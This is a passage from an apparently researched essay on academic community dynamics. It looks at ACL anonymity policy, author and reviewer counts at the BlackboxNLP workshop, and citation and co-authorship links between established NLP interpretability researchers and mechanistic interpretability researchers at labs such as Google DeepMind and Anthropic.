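Under ACL's old policy, an anonymity period began one month before the submission deadline and lasted until authors learned the decision or withdrew the paper. If they posted or updated a preprint under their own names during that time, the conference would reject the paper. They could post an anonymous version, and preprints posted before the period were allowed.

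For EMNLP 2023, for example, the anonymity period began on 23 May, direct submissions closed on 23 June, and authors heard the result on 6 October. Someone who finished a paper on 1 June could post it immediately under their own name or submit it to EMNLP, but not both. If they chose to submit, they had to stay silent or anonymous for about four months. That was a long wait for people used to discussing results on a forum within days.

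On 12 January 2024, ACL adopted a new anonymity policy recommended by a working group, starting with the 15 February 2024 deadline. Papers under review must still be anonymous, but authors may post and discuss named versions at any time, though ACL warns them against too much publicity. ACL Rolling Review tries to give more weight to reviews from people who do not know who the authors are.

The old rule could explain why mechanistic interpretability researchers avoided the IA track, but it explains much less about BlackboxNLP. In 2023, before the policy changed, BlackboxNLP accepted papers "without any restrictions on when they were posted" as preprints. Its 2023 call also invited two-page abstracts of work that had already appeared outside NLP, so researchers could have presented a published ICLR paper without writing a new one (BlackboxNLP). Some may not have known about these exceptions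 and assumed that ACL's general rule applied. The end of the rule should have affected the track most, but this can't be checked without official figures on the track's authors.

### Authors from the laboratories

The proceedings provide a firmer but imperfect test of "rarely attend". They print authors' names without affiliations, so the tally below depends on identifying people from other sources. ICML's page lists both Nanda and Conmy at Google DeepMind in 2024. Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen work on interpretability at Anthropic. The table rests on the assumption that Nanda was already at Google DeepMind in 2023, and its figures are minimums.

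| Year | Archival papers | With an identified Google DeepMind author | With an identified Anthropic author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 29 | 1 (*Emergent Linear Representations*) | 0 |
| 2024 | 35 | 4 (*Gemma Scope*, *Copy Suppression*, the sentiment and attribution patching papers) | 0 |
| 2025 | 32 | 0 | 1 (*Circuit-Tracer*) |

The 2026 proceedings have yet to appear.

Six of 96 papers is a small share, which supports Saphra and Wiegreffe's general impression, but four of the six appeared in the same volume as *Mechanistic?*. According to the BlackboxNLP program, the session in which Saphra and Wiegreffe presented their paper had only one other talk, given within the same half hour. It was on *Gemma Scope*, a major release from Google DeepMind whose ten authors include Nanda and Conmy, and which came from the community whose absence *Mechanistic?* describes.

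The organizers chose three of the six papers in the table for talks, one each year. They chose 15 archival papers for talks across the three years, so the six supplied a fifth of the talks while making up about 6 per cent of the papers. With numbers this small, the difference could reflect the quality or interest of three particular papers, but it does not support the idea that the workshop was unwelcoming.

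Nanda or Conmy is listed last on all four of the 2024 papers, a position that often goes to the senior researcher. The rise that year may therefore reflect the decisions of two people more than a change in their community. This would help explain why neither has a paper in the 2025 BlackboxNLP volume. The 2025 workshop was in Suzhou, and the long journey may have discouraged some British and American researchers, although the organizers allowed online presentations.

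At least two of the four papers from 2024 had been in circulation since 2023. ICML's organizers cite the study of copy suppression as a 2023 work, and Saphra and Wiegreffe do the same for the study of sentiment. The dates fit, but the invitation and the panel may not have prompted these two papers. Their authors may have answered Belinkov's call, or they may have needed a venue for finished papers, and only they could say which.

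People from safety programs are much harder to count. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe MATS, which trains newcomers to AI safety research, as a key way into interpretability since 2021 for people from outside machine learning, but a list of names doesn't show who took part in it. The 2023 volume has a paper on whether language models answer ambiguous questions consistently. One of its authors, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, also worked on the side effects of model editing, research that the ICML organizers cite. Whether he counts depends on how one defines the community.

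The tally probably misses some extended abstracts too. A paper presented as an extended abstract can still be submitted to a machine learning conference, so this is where one would look for the missing community. The 2023 abstracts included a study of "backtracking circuits" by Abhay Sheshadri, Jannik Brinkmann and Victor Levoso. Brinkmann later helped organize a mechanistic interpretability workshop in New England. But the printed programs list only titles for the 18 abstracts from 2024 and the 26 from 2025.

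Reviewing differs from other kinds of participation because it is work for the venue itself. Brinkmann reviewed for BlackboxNLP in 2024. Nanda, Conmy, Lindsey and Ameisen do not appear on its reviewer lists for 2023, 2024 or 2025.

### Citing each other and writing together

Publishing at the same workshop and citing each other's papers are separate kinds of contact, and several of the complaints that Saphra and Wiegreffe collected from social media were about citation. In 2023, Belinkov called one paper "important work" but objected that it failed to engage with a large body of research from the previous five years. Others accused the newcomers of reinventing probing or presenting old results as new. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that popular tutorials often began their history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, which would leave out most of what BlackboxNLP had published.

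These posts are good evidence that established researchers felt ignored, but weaker evidence about one community, because their targets are hard to classify. Belinkov addressed his complaint to Andy Zou and Dan Hendrycks, apparently about their work on representation engineering. A year later the ICML organizers listed that approach as a "non-mechanistic" alternative that mechanistic methods ought to beat. The paper may count against the mechanistic interpretability community if that community is defined culturally, but the organizers' technical definition places it outside.

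In a 2022 guide to the field, Nanda credited activation patching to a paper on model editing published that year. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two 2020 papers, one by Vig and colleagues and one by Geiger and colleagues, had already applied the technique to neural networks. The Geiger paper appeared at BlackboxNLP. By 2024 the ICML organizers, including Nanda, were citing Vig's 2020 paper and later work by Geiger in their discussion of the technique, but not the 2020 workshop paper. Acknowledgment improved in this case, but Geiger helped to prepare the page, and one case can't show how often the two communities cite each other. No count of those citations seems to exist. The clearest example in the other direction is the 2026 Reproducibility Challenge, in which BlackboxNLP's organizers cited LessWrong posts.

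Joint papers are stronger evidence of contact, because co-authors normally have to agree on a question, a method and a conclusion. Geiger and Nanda wrote the 2024 study of sentiment with two other co-authors. The Anthropic researchers Lindsey and Ameisen wrote *Circuit-Tracer*, which appeared at BlackboxNLP, with Mateusz Piotrowski and Michael Hanna. Hanna is well established at the workshop, having co-written its 2023 paper on gender bias and reviewed for it every year from 2023 to 2025.

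One person's career may provide an earlier link between the two communities. The 2021 BlackboxNLP volume includes a paper on sparse word embeddings by Adly Templeton, who tried to express each word as a combination of a few readable parts. An Adly Templeton is also the second-named author of Anthropic's influential 2023 report on sparse autoencoders and the first-named author of its 2024 successor. The uncommon name and closely related subjects make it very likely that this is the same person, though they don't prove it. Saphra and Wiegreffe list seven earlier NLP papers on sparse encoding to show that the idea was not new to their community, but they don't include the 2021 paper. If this is the same Templeton, they missed a researcher who published on sparse representations at their own workshop before working on them at Anthropic.
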